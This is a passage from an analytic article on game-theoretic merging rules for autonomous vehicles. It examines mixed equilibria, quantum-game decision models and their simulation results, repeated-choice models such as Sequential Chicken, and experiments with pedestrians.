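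One reply to this objection is to read the odds as describing a population of cars in which no car randomises, an interpretation Osborne treats as equivalent. Nine out of 13 cars always go, four out of 13 always yield, and chance only determines which cars meet. A company could build such a fleet by fixing each car's choice at the factory, but two yielding cars that met would then stay stuck for good.

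Another reply is that real payoffs vary a little from trip to trip. Suppose the value of going depends slightly on how late a car's passenger is, which the other car can't see. Each car then has a definite best action and doesn't need to choose at random. If this private adjustment to the payoff is equally likely to be anything between −1 and +1 point, each car goes in two thirds of encounters. As the range of adjustments shrinks toward zero, that share approaches 9/13.

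A third reply concerns whether a population would return to the equilibrium odds after a disturbance. If fewer than 9/13 of the cars go, going has a higher expected payoff than yielding, so the share that goes rises again if cars copy the more successful choice. If more than 9/13 go, yielding does better and the share falls. Among walkers who step left or right, by contrast, Baek and colleagues show that any small majority for one side grows, and they conclude that a convention of choosing at random is unlikely to emerge.

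The mixed equilibrium is stable only if cars can't condition their choices on their roles. Suppose ramp cars and lane cars learn separately. If ramp cars start to go slightly more often, yielding becomes the better choice for lane cars, which makes going even better for ramp cars, and the population ends up at the ramp-first equilibrium. In the same way, a small increase in how often lane cars go leads to the lane-first equilibrium. On a real ramp, each car can see which lane is ending, so the mixed equilibrium would probably not last.

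Even if the ramp car expects the lane car to play the equilibrium, it can get the same expected payoff more safely by going only 3/13 of the time (23%). If the lane car goes, the ramp car gets 4 with probability 10/13. If the lane car yields, the ramp car gets 10 with probability 3/13 and 1 with probability 10/13. Its expected payoff is 40/13 in both cases. If it uses the equilibrium odds instead, its expected payoff is only 1.23 against a lane car that always goes. Lanzetti and colleagues found that the mixed equilibrium of their game between a car and a family at the kerb is similarly fragile.

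*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) discusses games that John Harsanyi called "unprofitable", in which equilibrium pays each player only what that player could guarantee alone. It cites Robert Aumann's remark that in such games it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". The merge as a whole isn't unprofitable, because its pure equilibria pay 10 and 4, but Aumann's doubt applies to its mixed equilibrium, which pays each car only the 3.08 it could guarantee alone. If both cars use the odds of 3/13 that guarantee this payoff, each still gets 3.08, and they crash in 5.3% of encounters instead of 47.9%.

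The guaranteed odds have a weakness too, since a car facing them does much better by always going (7.69 against 1.69). They also can't match the pure equilibria. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in games with two actions per player, mutual safe play never beats every equilibrium for both players.

### The case for randomising anyway

Identical cars in a symmetric situation never take opposite roles unless they randomise, so having exactly one car go in 42.6% of encounters, or even in 14.7%, is an improvement. Osborne makes the general argument with witnesses to a crime, each of whom would like someone else to phone the police. If the witnesses differ, a norm such as "the oldest calls" can settle who does it. If they don't differ, or don't know that they do, they have no way to coordinate, and an equilibrium in which they all use the same odds is more convincing. His theorem that every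 symmetric game with finitely many actions has a symmetric equilibrium means that a fleet running one program can always find odds that are a best response when every other car uses them too.

Randomising also favours neither car. At the equilibrium odds, each car goes first alone in 21.3% of encounters. A pure equilibrium gives one car 10 and the other 4 every time, and companies may find it hard to agree on which car should get the 10.

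The obvious deterministic alternative is always to yield. Michieli and Badia chose payoffs that make stopping the better action for an autonomous vehicle whatever the cyclist does, so their cyclist always rides across in front of one. They worry that pedestrians and cyclists would come to dominate the road. At the merge, however, a car that always yields gets 4 against a driver who always goes, more than it gets from the mixed equilibrium. The strategy fails when the car meets a copy of itself, because both yield and each gets 1. Randomising is therefore mainly useful when similar machines meet, and is a poor way to deal with a driver who is clearly going to go.

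If both cars independently go with the same probability p in a single draw, the probability that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. No choice of payoffs or way of deriving p can raise this limit. Independent cars can exceed it only by using different probabilities, up to the extreme where one always goes and the other always yields, and they must then know which car uses which probability. A single coin toss that both cars could see would avoid this problem and give each an average payoff of 7, almost twice what the best private probabilities can achieve.

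## How did uniform, mixed and quantum-game rules perform in simulated merges?

Essalmi and colleagues tested the two classical rules, two ordinary driving programs and three versions of a rule adapted from quantum game theory in highway-env, a driving simulator that Leurent released in 2018. They ran the merge thousands of times with varying starting positions and speeds. For each rule, the ramp car picked its action at random, using the odds that the rule produced. The lane car accelerated half the time and slowed down the other half, whatever the rule under test, which they say was to make it unpredictable.

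The two ordinary programs are MOBIL and COR-MP. MOBIL is a rule meant to limit the braking that a lane change forces on everyone. COR-MP, an earlier planner by the same group, scores possible manoeuvres and picks the best one. The table below shows the merge results, with the remainder added in the last column.

| Rule | Collisions | Successes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum rule QG-U1-1 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0% |
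| Mixed equilibrium | 48.0% | 43.0% | 9.0% |
| Quantum rule QG-U1-2 | 25.3% | 49.5% | 25.2% |
| Uniform play | 25.2% | 50.2% | 24.6% |
| COR-MP | 3.5% | 84.1% | 12.4% |
| MOBIL | 3.1% | 83.9% | 13.0% |
| Quantum rule QG-G4 | 2.8% | 90.2% | 7.0% |

The quantum rule QG-G4 has the fewest collisions and the most successes. Its 0.3-point lead over MOBIL on collisions could be due to chance, even with several thousand episodes for each rule, but its lead of about six points on successes is too large to be chance.

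### Checking the results against the theory

The uniform row is almost exactly what we should see if the two cars each choose at random, with equal odds, whether to go or wait (25% collisions, 50% with exactly one car going, 25% standoffs). Successes must therefore include merging behind the lane car, since otherwise the success rate would be nearer 25%.

The results in the mixed row don't match the described setup. The lane car was supposed to toss a fair coin while the ramp car went with the equilibrium probability of 9/13, which should produce collisions in 34.6% of encounters and successes in 50%. The simulator gave 48.0% and 43.0%, close to the 47.9% and 42.6% expected if both cars go with probability 9/13. With thousands of episodes, a 13-point gap in the collision rate isn't noise. Most likely, both cars used the equilibrium probabilities in these runs, contrary to the description.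 The row also fits the correct formula for the lane car's probability and not the misprinted one, which would have produced collisions in 62% of encounters.

Whichever odds the lane car used for the mixed row, a fair coin puts a hard limit on every rule in the table. Suppose the ramp car goes with probability p, and the lane car tosses its coin independently. Exactly one car goes with probability

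p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

Whether a car always goes, always yields or goes with some probability p in between, exactly one car goes in half of all encounters. Changing p affects only how the other half divides between collisions (p/2 of all encounters) and standoffs. To keep collisions to 2.8%, a car would have to go about 5.6% of the time, and the success rate would still be only 50%.

So no rule can reach 90%, or MOBIL's 84%, with one independent choice against this lane car. Either the ramp car's choice was correlated with the lane car's, or the cars chose more than once in an episode. With the ordinary programs, the cars clearly chose more than once. Essalmi and colleagues describe COR-MP as often slowing down, letting the lane car pass and merging behind it, and sometimes getting stuck when the two cars end up side by side. Choosing repeatedly helps a lot. If the lane car tossed a fresh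 coin each time, a ramp car that always yielded would have a clear gap by the third toss in 87.5% of encounters and by the fourth in 93.8%, with no collisions.

The uniform and mixed rows, by contrast, look like single draws, so comparing them with MOBIL mixes up the quality of the rule with the number of chances it had.

The roundabout results fit the theory less well. With the roundabout payoffs, a car at the mixed equilibrium goes 60% of the time, so it should collide in 36% of encounters with a car playing the same way and in 30% of encounters with a car that goes half the time. The reported rate is 28.6%. Uniform play should give 25% collisions but gave 47.5%. QG-U1-1, which always accelerates, should collide with a car that goes half the time in 50% of episodes but did so in only 19%. The four cells of the payoff table probably describe the simulated traffic poorly, because whether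 a car that idles or accelerates hits the other car can depend on where the two started. QG-G4 again did best, with 1.3% collisions and 98.7% successes, against 7.9% and 92.1% for the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead.

### The quantum rule, step by step

The quantum rules follow a scheme from *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies* (Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein, 1999). The only physics needed to follow it is that quantum theory works with amplitudes instead of probabilities. An amplitude is a number whose squared size is a probability. Unlike a probability, it can be negative or involve i, the square root of −1, so two amplitudes can cancel.

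Each car has a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, where 0 stands for Go and 1 for Yield. Two qubits together have four amplitudes, one for each cell of the payoff table. The rule QG-G4 then works as follows:

1. **Start.** The cell "ramp car yields, lane car goes" has amplitude 1, and the other three have 0.
2. **Entangle.** This step blends each cell with its opposite, the cell in which both cars do the reverse. A parameter called gamma sets the strength, from 0 (no effect) to π/2 (full entanglement). At full strength, each cell's new amplitude is its old one minus i times its opposite's, all divided by √2.
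3. **Operate.** Each car applies an operation to its own qubit. The ramp car always applies the identity, which does nothing.
4. **Disentangle.** This step reverses step 2, with a plus sign in place of the minus.
5. **Read out.** Squaring the size of each amplitude gives four probabilities, and the ramp car draws its action from them.

If neither car does anything in step 3, step 4 undoes step 2 and restores the starting state. Essalmi and colleagues highlight a case in which the lane car instead applies an operation called sigma-z, which flips the sign of the amplitude of every state in which that car yields.

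After step 2, the lane-first cell has amplitude 1/√2 and the ramp-first cell has −i/√2. Sigma-z changes the ramp-first amplitude to +i/√2. In step 4, the lane-first amplitude becomes (1/√2 + i × i/√2)/√2, which is 0 because i × i is −1. The ramp-first amplitude becomes (i/√2 + i × 1/√2)/√2, which is i. Its squared size is 1, so the game, which started with the lane car going first, is certain to end with the ramp car going first and getting 10.

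The ramp car gets a payoff of 10 in the ordinary ramp-first equilibrium, although Essalmi and colleagues call that payoff "almost impossible to reach in a classical game".

### Whose operation is it?

The ramp car did nothing in that example, and the lane car's operation produced the result. This table gives the results for the lane car's other available operations, calculated from the published equations with the ramp car on the identity, full entanglement and the same start.

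| Lane car's operation | What it does | Outcome | Ramp car gets | Lane car gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | Lane-first | 4 | 10 |
| Sigma-x | Reverses the lane car's own action | Both yield | 1 | 1 |
| Sigma-y | Reverses the ramp car's action | Both go | 0 | 0 |
| Sigma-z | Reverses both actions | Ramp-first | 10 | 4 |
| Hadamard | Mixes sigma-x and sigma-z | Half ramp-first, half standoff | 5.5 | 2.5 |

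(Essalmi and colleagues remark that sigma-x and sigma-y give the same outcomes. By their equations, that holds without entanglement but fails with it.)

A lane car maximizing its own payoff would pick the identity and get 10. The ramp car gets its 10 only if the lane car picks an operation that lowers the lane car's payoff by 6 points. But no lane car, human-driven or autonomous, picks any of these operations. The ramp car's computer does the calculation for both qubits and has to assume an operation for the other driver. Essalmi and colleagues say their models run in real time on a standard computer, which only has to multiply a few four-by-four tables of numbers. They also write that at full entanglement one player's decision instantly affects the other. That describes the numbers in the computer, but nothing links the two cars on the road.

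Two of the operations, sigma-y and sigma-z, have no equivalent in driving because they reverse the other car's action. A real car can reverse only its own action, by braking instead of accelerating.

QG-G4's simulator results also can't come from a single draw with one fixed operation for the lane car, because the table would then give a success rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on the row. The simulated rate was 90.2%, with collisions in 2.8% of cases and neither outcome in 7.0%, so the cars probably had several chances. Essalmi and colleagues credit the rule with strong adaptability to the lane car's uncertain behaviour, but the starting state, the entanglement and the ramp car's operation are all fixed in advance, so any adaptation must have relied on information from outside the circuit.

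The two QG-U1 rules are easier to interpret because they are equivalent to classical rules. QG-U1-1 uses no entanglement. Its settings make the ramp car go every time, while the lane car chooses between its two moves with equal probability. Essalmi and colleagues found these settings by searching for the highest expected payoff, which is 5 points, and the ramp car's move is the classical best response to a lane car that plays this way. In QG-U1-2, both cars leave the quantum state unchanged, so the entangling and disentangling steps cancel and the circuit keeps its initial even spread over the four cells. This is the same as uniform play, and the two rules have nearly identical results.

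Essalmi and colleagues also criticize classical rules as predictable because their odds never change, whereas quantum odds vary with gamma and the operations. But once a designer fixes those settings, the quantum odds are constant too. Predictability also need not be a weakness in a merge. It hurts a player in matching pennies, where an opponent can exploit it, but a lane car that can predict that the ramp car will go has good reason to yield.

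### Does the quantum version settle who goes first?

Even if both cars could apply these operations to real qubits, and a referee measured the result and enforced it, the question of which car goes first would still be open.

If both cars do nothing, the result is lane-first. The ramp car would do better by applying sigma-z, which reverses both actions and gives ramp-first. The lane car would then apply sigma-z too, which restores lane-first. The ramp car would go back to doing nothing, which gives ramp-first again, and the lane car would then do the same, returning both to where they began. The example that gives the ramp car a payoff of 10 is one step in this cycle.

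Benjamin and Hayden (2000), in *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"*, proved that with full entanglement, each player can undo anything the other does by acting on their own qubit. Each player therefore always has a reply that produces their own favourite outcome. The two cars in the merge have different favourites, so no pair of definite operations can be an equilibrium. *Quantum games* (2019), a survey for mathematicians, gives the same result for nontrivial two-player, two-action games in general. Eisert and colleagues had found an equilibrium in their example only because they limited players to a subset of the possible operations. Benjamin and Hayden thought it unlikely that any physical constraint would produce that subset, since two permitted operations in a row can amount to a forbidden one.

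Equilibria exist again if the cars choose their operations at random. In Benjamin and Hayden's version, each player draws uniformly from all possible operations. Each player's expected payoff is then the average of the four payoffs, whatever the other player does. In the merge, this gives the same result as uniform play, but neither car can gain by deviating.

In a better equilibrium, each car tosses its own coin to choose between the identity and sigma-z. In every encounter one car then goes and the other yields, and each has an expected payoff of 7. No other operation does better against such an opponent. But tossing a coin between sigma-x and sigma-y works just as well if both cars do it, and if one car uses the first pair while the other uses the second, every encounter ends in a collision or a standoff. The payoffs give the cars no reason to prefer either pair, so they still have the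 selection problem they started with.

The same survey describes an earlier case of this. Marinatto and Weber made a quantum version of the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Renaming one car's actions makes the merge closely resemble that game. In their version, the two players share an entangled pair, and each may flip their half or leave it alone. The two equilibria, in which both players flip or neither does, give both players equal payoffs, which removes their conflict over which to choose. Critics pointed out that one player might still flip while the other doesn't. Marinatto and Weber answered that people would naturally stick to doing nothing. That is a fair answer, but it relies on a convention that the players bring to the game.

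### A shared coin does the same job

One coin toss that both cars can see gives the same outcomes at the same rates as the equilibrium worth 7 to each car, so that equilibrium doesn't require quantum theory. A rule that the ramp car always goes first reproduces the example in which that car gets 10.

Deckelbaum (2011), in *Quantum Correlated Equilibria in Classical Complete Information Games*, proved a general reason for this. Suppose players in an ordinary game share a real entangled state, cannot communicate, and choose their moves by measuring their own parts of the state. If they choose once, at the same time, and nobody has private information, then a classical device that draws an outcome and tells each player their part in it can produce any stable pattern of outcomes they can reach this way. His simplest example resembles the merge. One outcome gives the players payoffs of 5 and 1,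 another gives 1 and 5, and the two failures give zero. The players can reach each good outcome half the time by sharing either an entangled pair or a coin flip.

A classical device can sustain some patterns that no entangled state of the kind he allows can, because a player can gain by tampering with their own qubits before measuring them. The classical device is therefore strictly more powerful for one-shot games. The advantage of entanglement is that nobody has to run the device or be trusted with it.

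*Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* (2016) shows that some games in which players know different things have better equilibria with entanglement than without it, and cites Zhang's proof that no such advantage exists in games of full information. Deckelbaum also found an advantage in some games with several moves. The standard merging table has neither hidden urgency nor a sequence of decisions, but one can't rule out that real entangled particles would be useful in a richer model that had either.

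*Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems* (2026) suggests where entanglement might be useful. It studies systems that must coordinate faster than messages can travel between them, and proves that under certain conditions entanglement beats every classical strategy that uses no communication. Two cars at a ramp don't fit this case well, because a radio signal crosses 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond and a merge takes seconds. Cars that lack a common radio standard are also unlikely to share a supply of entangled particles.

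### The argument over quantum games

Physicists argued over most of these points long before anyone applied the scheme to cars. Eisert and colleagues used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. With their payoffs, each player gets 1 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate. Their quantum version adds a move, Q, and both players choosing Q is an equilibrium in which each gets 3.

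They raised the objection that the players could instead telephone their chosen operations to a judge, who would calculate the four probabilities and throw a four-sided die weighted to match. They replied that this would require sending four real numbers, so the quantum version needs less communication, and that in an environment with limited resources only quantum mechanics could implement the game. Essalmi and colleagues can't use that defence, because their ramp car acts as the judge. It calculates the four probabilities on an ordinary computer, without being told the lane car's choice.

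van Enk and Pike (2002), in *Classical Rules in Quantum Games*, made two complaints about the scheme, that its solutions are "neither quantum mechanical, nor solve the classical game". On the first, they wrote Q into the payoff table as an ordinary third move. A player who chooses Q against a classical move gets the payoff that would have followed if the other player had made the opposite choice. Nothing in that rule or in the enlarged table is quantum mechanical. On the second, games are defined by their rules, so a game with an extra move is a different game, and solving it leaves the original where it was. They compared Shor's algorithm, which uses quantum mechanics but solves the same factoring problem that everyone had before. They added that handing the players an entangled state gives them correlated signals, which the rules of a noncooperative game forbid.

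Three replies are worth weighing:

- Vyas and Benjamin argued in 2017 that a randomised quantum strategy in the Hawk-Dove game, a relative of Chicken, gives payoffs that the classical game cannot match. Groisman (2018), in *When quantum games can be played classically*, answered that their comparison combined payoffs from two different starting states in one table. He also noticed that their best payoff is guaranteed only if the players agree in advance which of them will flip their qubit and which will not. For two cars at a ramp, that agreement is the whole difficulty.
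- Khan, Solmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum games*, reply that the complaint proves too much. Randomising also adds new moves to a game, and few people object to mixed strategies on that ground. As for correlation, they say, entanglement can be seen as an honest referee who passes messages to the players, and classical game theory has long studied games with such referees.
- Frackiewicz (2020), in *Nonclassical rules in quantum games*, makes a similar case in more detail. A mixed strategy needs a coin and a quantum strategy needs a quantum device, and in both cases the result is always one of the original four outcomes. He also shows that a three-move table leaves out part of the scheme, because the full range of operations produces interference that no random choice between the listed moves can copy.

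Frackiewicz seems right that van Enk and Pike's small table doesn't capture the whole scheme. But he also proves that players can reach exactly the same payoffs with quantum operations as with a classical correlated strategy, which is a shared random draw over the four outcomes. In his example, a Battle of the Sexes that pays 4 and 2 or 2 and 4, the quantum scheme gives each player 3. A shared coin toss does the same, though independent randomising cannot. His argument supports the scheme as a legitimate extension of a game, but it gives a car designer no reason to prefer the scheme to a shared coin toss.

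For merging, the dispute depends on whether the added equipment exists. Mixed strategies can be used on a real ramp because any car can carry its own random number generator. The quantum scheme needs a source that sends each car half of an entangled pair, a device that takes both halves back and measures them, and two cars that obey the result. If a ramp had a trusted device that both cars obeyed, the device could tell one of them to go without using entanglement.

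### The 2026 follow-up

Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi (2026), in *Multi-Player, Multi-Strategy Quantum Game Model*, extended the approach to three vehicles with three actions each. Payoffs now depend on the traffic situation and range from 0 to 1, accounting for safety, comfort and efficiency. The software first looks for an action that is best whatever the others do, then for a single pure equilibrium, and uses the quantum circuit only if both searches fail. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff instead of drawing one at random.

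In the merging tests, COR-MP had the lowest collision rate but also the lowest success rate, because its caution often left it stuck on the ramp. QGDM-G, the version of the quantum model that uses fixed operations, had the highest success rate. In the roundabouts, the quantum models did better than the others on both measures, and the gap widened with three vehicles. The interacting cars again chose their actions at random with equal odds.

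The published settings make it hard to attribute these results to quantum effects. For two cars and two actions, the model gives the ramp car the identity and the lane car sigma-y, with full entanglement and the same start as before. By the equations, that puts all the probability on both cars going. The expected payoff weights each outcome by the joint probability of the two actions, so yielding scores 0 because it has no probability. Merging scores the value of a collision, which can't be below 0 on this scale, so the ramp car either merges or faces a tie. If the software instead treats sigma-y like sigma-x, as a remark in the 2025 paper suggests, all the probability falls on both cars yielding, and the ramp car always yields. In both cases, the circuit produces a fixed action that doesn't depend on the lane car's behaviour.

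The three-vehicle version uses different settings, and its circuit starts from an even spread over all outcomes. If the starting amplitudes are all equal, the entangling step has no effect. The ramp car's result is Go with probability 75% and Yield with probability 25%, and each of the other vehicles independently gets either result with probability 50%. The vehicles' results are therefore uncorrelated. The circuit only weights the ramp car's payoff from going three times as heavily as its payoff from yielding, which a designer could do in one line of ordinary code. Essalmi and colleagues say these were the best-performing settings they found, but a search over settings can find a useful bias without quantum physics contributing anything.

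The highway test had four lanes, with other traffic driven by the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL. The choices were to change lanes to the left or right, or to stay in lane. The test ran hundreds of times instead of thousands.

| Method | Collisions | Mean gap ahead | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COR-MP | 3 | 85.5 m | 21.0 m/s |
| Uniform play | 1 | 27.5 m | 21.9 m/s |
| Mixed equilibrium | 1 | 27.0 m | 21.7 m/s |
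| Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL | 0 | 61.3 m | 21.3 m/s |
| Equal odds over the pure equilibria | 0 | 27.6 m | 22.0 m/s |
| QGDM-G | 0 | 27.5 m | 21.8 m/s |
| QGDM-U | 0 | 26.0 m | 21.6 m/s |

Each method had between zero and three collisions, too few to rank the methods. Even if a method had no collisions in 300 runs, its true collision rate could be about 1%. The classical rule that picks evenly among the pure equilibria matched the quantum models on collisions and was slightly faster. Under every method, vehicles kept to their lane for more than 93% of manoeuvres, so they seldom had to settle who would go first.

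## What changes when vehicles can choose again as they approach?

If two cars each choose once, independently and with the same odds, they can merge successfully in at most half of their encounters. But a ramp usually gives them more than one chance to choose. A car that starts to accelerate may see the other accelerating too, brake, and try again a second later.

### Retries that cost nothing

Suppose each car chooses to go or yield with equal probability, and that whenever both go or both yield, they notice in time to undo it and choose again. Each round settles the order with probability one half, so the chance that it is still unsettled after n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, or one in eight after three rounds and about one in a thousand after ten. Settling the order takes two rounds on average, and it would take longer if both cars used any other shared probability of going.

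However, the vehicles need enough road to complete twenty rounds. If each round takes half a second, a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 250 metres over the twenty rounds.

Retrying without a penalty works for two copies of the same program but not for two rival companies. A car that always goes will beat a car that tosses a coin every time, after two rounds on average, and collect 10. If both companies see this, neither car ever yields. A small penalty for each failed round restores an equilibrium, but a poor one. Suppose both cars lose 1 point per failed round and the other payoffs stay as in the standard table. In the mixed equilibrium, each car then goes 86% of the time and the order takes 4.2 rounds on average to settle. Each car's expected payoff is 3.84, less than the 4 it would have got by letting the other car through at the start.

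### Retries when a crash is final

Cars can't always brake in time, so a crash now ends the encounter with a payoff of −100. If exactly one car goes, the payoffs are 10 and 4, as before. If both yield, each loses 1 point for the delay and they play again from the same position.

Let p be the probability that each car goes in a given round, and V what each expects from the whole encounter. In equilibrium, going and yielding must both be worth V:

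- Go: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p = V
- Yield: 4p + (1 − p)(V − 1) = V

The second line rearranges to V = 5 − 1/p. Putting that into the first gives 10 − 110p = 5 − 1/p, and multiplying through by p gives

110p² − 5p − 1 = 0

The positive solution is p = 0.121. In any round, both cars go with probability p², and at least one goes, ending the encounter, with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p). The share of encounters that end in a crash is the first probability divided by the second, p/(2 − p), or 6.4%.

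That is about ten times the rate for a single draw with the same penalty, because every standoff here eventually ends in a merge or a crash. The cars also go more often in each round, 12% of the time instead of 8%, because a standoff now leads to another round worth −4.28 points instead of being worth 1 point.

| Crash payoff | Odds of Go in each round | Encounters that end in a crash | Average rounds | Each car expects |
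|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 12.1% | 6.4% | 4.4 | −3.3 |
| −1,000 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 15 | −24 |
| −10,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 49 | −93 |

Raising the crash penalty reduces the crash rate slowly. For large penalties, p is close to one divided by the square root of the penalty, so halving the crash rate requires quadrupling the penalty. A rate of one crash per million merges would take a penalty of about 250 billion points, compared with 4.5 million with a single draw, and the cars would need 250,000 rounds on average. This happens because delay now lowers a car's payoff, and rival cars accept some risk of a crash to avoid waiting.

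A company that owned both cars could choose the probability that is best for the two together, but it would gain little. With a penalty of 100, the best common probability is 9.2%, which still leads to a crash in 4.8% of encounters and an expected payoff of −2.9 per car.

### Sequential Chicken

In that calculation the cars never get any closer, so every round is the same. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) accounts for the changing distance in a model called Sequential Chicken. The model covers an automated vehicle that meets either another vehicle at an unsigned intersection or a pedestrian at an unsigned crossing, and it treats the two cases as equivalent.

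The two parties approach the same point at right angles. The model divides each path into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both simultaneously choose SLOW, which moves them one square, or FAST, which moves them two. They can't steer, stop or signal, so each learns about the other only from its position. Each loses utility for every turn its journey takes, and both lose a great deal if they collide.

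Write v(y, x) for what the two can expect when they are y and x squares from the meeting point. Their choices lead to one of four new states, and these fill a two-by-two table:

| | Other: SLOW | Other: FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **One: SLOW** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **One: FAST** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

The value of the present state is what the players get at the equilibrium of this table. It depends on the values of states closer to the end, so a computer starts with the final outcomes (a crash or a safe passage), whose values are known, and works backwards, solving one small game per state. The calculation must end because both players always move forward. The model doesn't allow full stops because two stopped players could wait for ever, and the calculation might then not end.

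The last choice that matters shows where the probabilities come from. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) uses a version of the game in which a crash happens if both players are on square 0 or 1 at the same time. Suppose each player is three squares away. If both choose FAST, they land on square 1 and crash. If both choose SLOW, they land on square 2, and from there every pair of moves ends in a crash. They avoid a crash only if they choose differently. Suppose also that giving way loses a player one second, that a crash counts as losing 100, and that the other player chooses FAST with probability g. Then the expected loss is 100g for FAST and g + 100(1 − g) for SLOW. The two are equal at g = 100/199, almost exactly one half.

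Further out, two FAST moves in a row only bring the players closer, and one of them still has plenty of turns to give way, so the probability of yielding is low. It rises towards one half as the distance shrinks. The probability that a player has yielded at some point approaches 1 but never reaches it, which leaves a small chance of a collision.

A single unequal random draw is enough to break the tie. If one car slows and the other doesn't, their distances differ, both can see it, and from then on each has a definite best move. The cars' positions preserve the result, so no further draws are needed. In the repeated game above, a standoff changes nothing that either car can see.

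### Which equilibrium, and who has more to lose

Each of those small games can have several equilibria, just as the merge can when it is modelled as a single table. Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe meta-strategy convergence, a rule that Fox and colleagues proposed for this problem. A player lists the equilibria and, where possible, removes those that are worse for everyone or that treat the players unequally. It then mixes the remaining ones in equal parts. The mixture usually isn't an equilibrium, so the player simulates fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly picks its best reply to the other's average behaviour so far, until the averages settle.

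In the standard table the players are interchangeable, so the rule has to end at the mixed equilibrium.

The rule has more effect when the two cars' payoffs differ. Suppose a crash costs the ramp car 100 and the lane car's payoffs stay the same. In an equal mix of ramp-first and lane-first, each car goes half the time. The ramp car's best reply to that is to yield, and the lane car's is to go. Each choice reinforces the other, so the rule ends at lane-first, and the car with more to lose gives way. This is much closer to what people would expect than the mixed equilibrium, in which the car with the larger penalty goes more often.

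*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this work by Camara and Fox, reports that the full model gives the same pattern, with the side that a crash would hurt more yielding more often. The review draws the unwelcome conclusion that buying a heavy vehicle can be rational because other people will get out of its way. On a ramp, the same rule would favour lorries over cars.

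This depends on both sides using the rule and agreeing about each other's payoffs. Fox and colleagues argue that two rational players would arrive at the rule without communicating. Software from two companies might not, and the rule can only roughly describe how a human drives.

### The car that always yields

The model leaves some chance of a collision because a car that always gives way can get stuck. If the other party knows the car will always yield, FAST is that party's better choice on every turn, and the car loses every encounter. Losing one encounter only means merging just behind. In a steady stream of people or cars, though, there is always another one to yield to, so the car doesn't move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

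Trials of automated minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, provide some evidence for this. People learned within days that the vehicles stopped for any obstacle, and some then stepped out in front of them on purpose, mostly for fun (Camara and Fox, 2020, *Game Theory For Self-Driving Cars*). Other vehicles took advantage too (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018, *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*). But it happened about once every three hours, which is a nuisance for passengers and far from enough to immobilize a bus.

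Suppose pushing in front saves a pedestrian two seconds, and the vehicle fails to yield with probability e. If being hit is as bad as losing C seconds, the pedestrian gains on average from pushing in when 2(1 − e) > eC. The threat of not yielding therefore deters the pedestrian only if e is above 2/(C + 2).

| What being hit costs, in seconds | Threat needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2 in a million |
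| 100 | 2% |
| 3 | 40% |

A tiny threat of collision is enough if people fear a crash as much as they should, but if they risk only something mildly unpleasant, the vehicle has to carry it out very often. The fitted penalty for a crash is therefore the number to look for in the experiments.

### What the experiments found

The early experiments had people play against each other, and they produced absurdly low estimates of how much players wanted to avoid a crash. Camara, Romano and colleagues sat eight pairs at a board with the crossing paths drawn on it. Each player secretly picked a card marked 1 or 2, and both moved at the same time. In half the games, the first player across won two chocolates and the second won one, while a collision left both with none. These payoffs rank the outcomes in the same order as the merge does. Players collided more often when chocolate was at stake. The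 fitted model gave them a clear interest in saving time and about zero interest in avoiding a crash.

In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues had nine pairs of people play the game by walking on floor squares, turn by turn. Judging by their moves, players considered a crash as bad as losing two thirds of a turn. When pairs walked freely, in the 2020 study that describes the selection rule, the estimate was half a turn, based on just 14 usable games. In both studies, about 11% of moves had to be attributed to error. In the laboratory, where a bump did them no harm, players evidently treated the task as a race.

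In *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) had 11 people cross a road in virtual reality in front of a car that played Sequential Chicken and slowed from 30 to 15 km/h when it yielded. The people crossed first in only 6 of 55 encounters. The best fit gave a crash a value of 330 and time a value of zero, and the data couldn't distinguish 330 from infinity. So the people were frightened, but we can't tell from this experiment how much. In a later test, with a small vehicle that slowed to 4 km/h, people crossed first in 34% of encounters.

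Soni and Fox ran the first test with a real vehicle, a small one-person pod that played Sequential Chicken against 27 pedestrians, who made 20 crossings each. Every half second, the software checked whether the pod and the pedestrian would reach the crossing point at nearly the same time. If so, it chose FAST or SLOW at random using the model's probabilities, and SLOW halved the pod's speed. The software treated a crash as being as bad as losing 100 seconds. For safety, the firmware capped the pod at 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a factor of about 3.5. A passenger held a switch that cut the motors when released.

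The recordings contained 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflicts in which a game had to be played. Pedestrians won 57% of these, but this is weak evidence of who is bolder, because after each crossing the experimenter moved the pod's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost. This was meant to produce many close contests, and it did, but it also pushed the win rate towards 50%. The experiment also had no pod that always yielded for comparison, so it can't show how much the threat helped the pod make progress.

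The better evidence is that the share of pedestrians who had yielded rose from about zero at 4 metres to nearly all by the end, following the S-shaped curve that the model predicts. The model fit poorly inside the last metre. It predicts that people there yield half the time, but almost all of them did, though few got that close.

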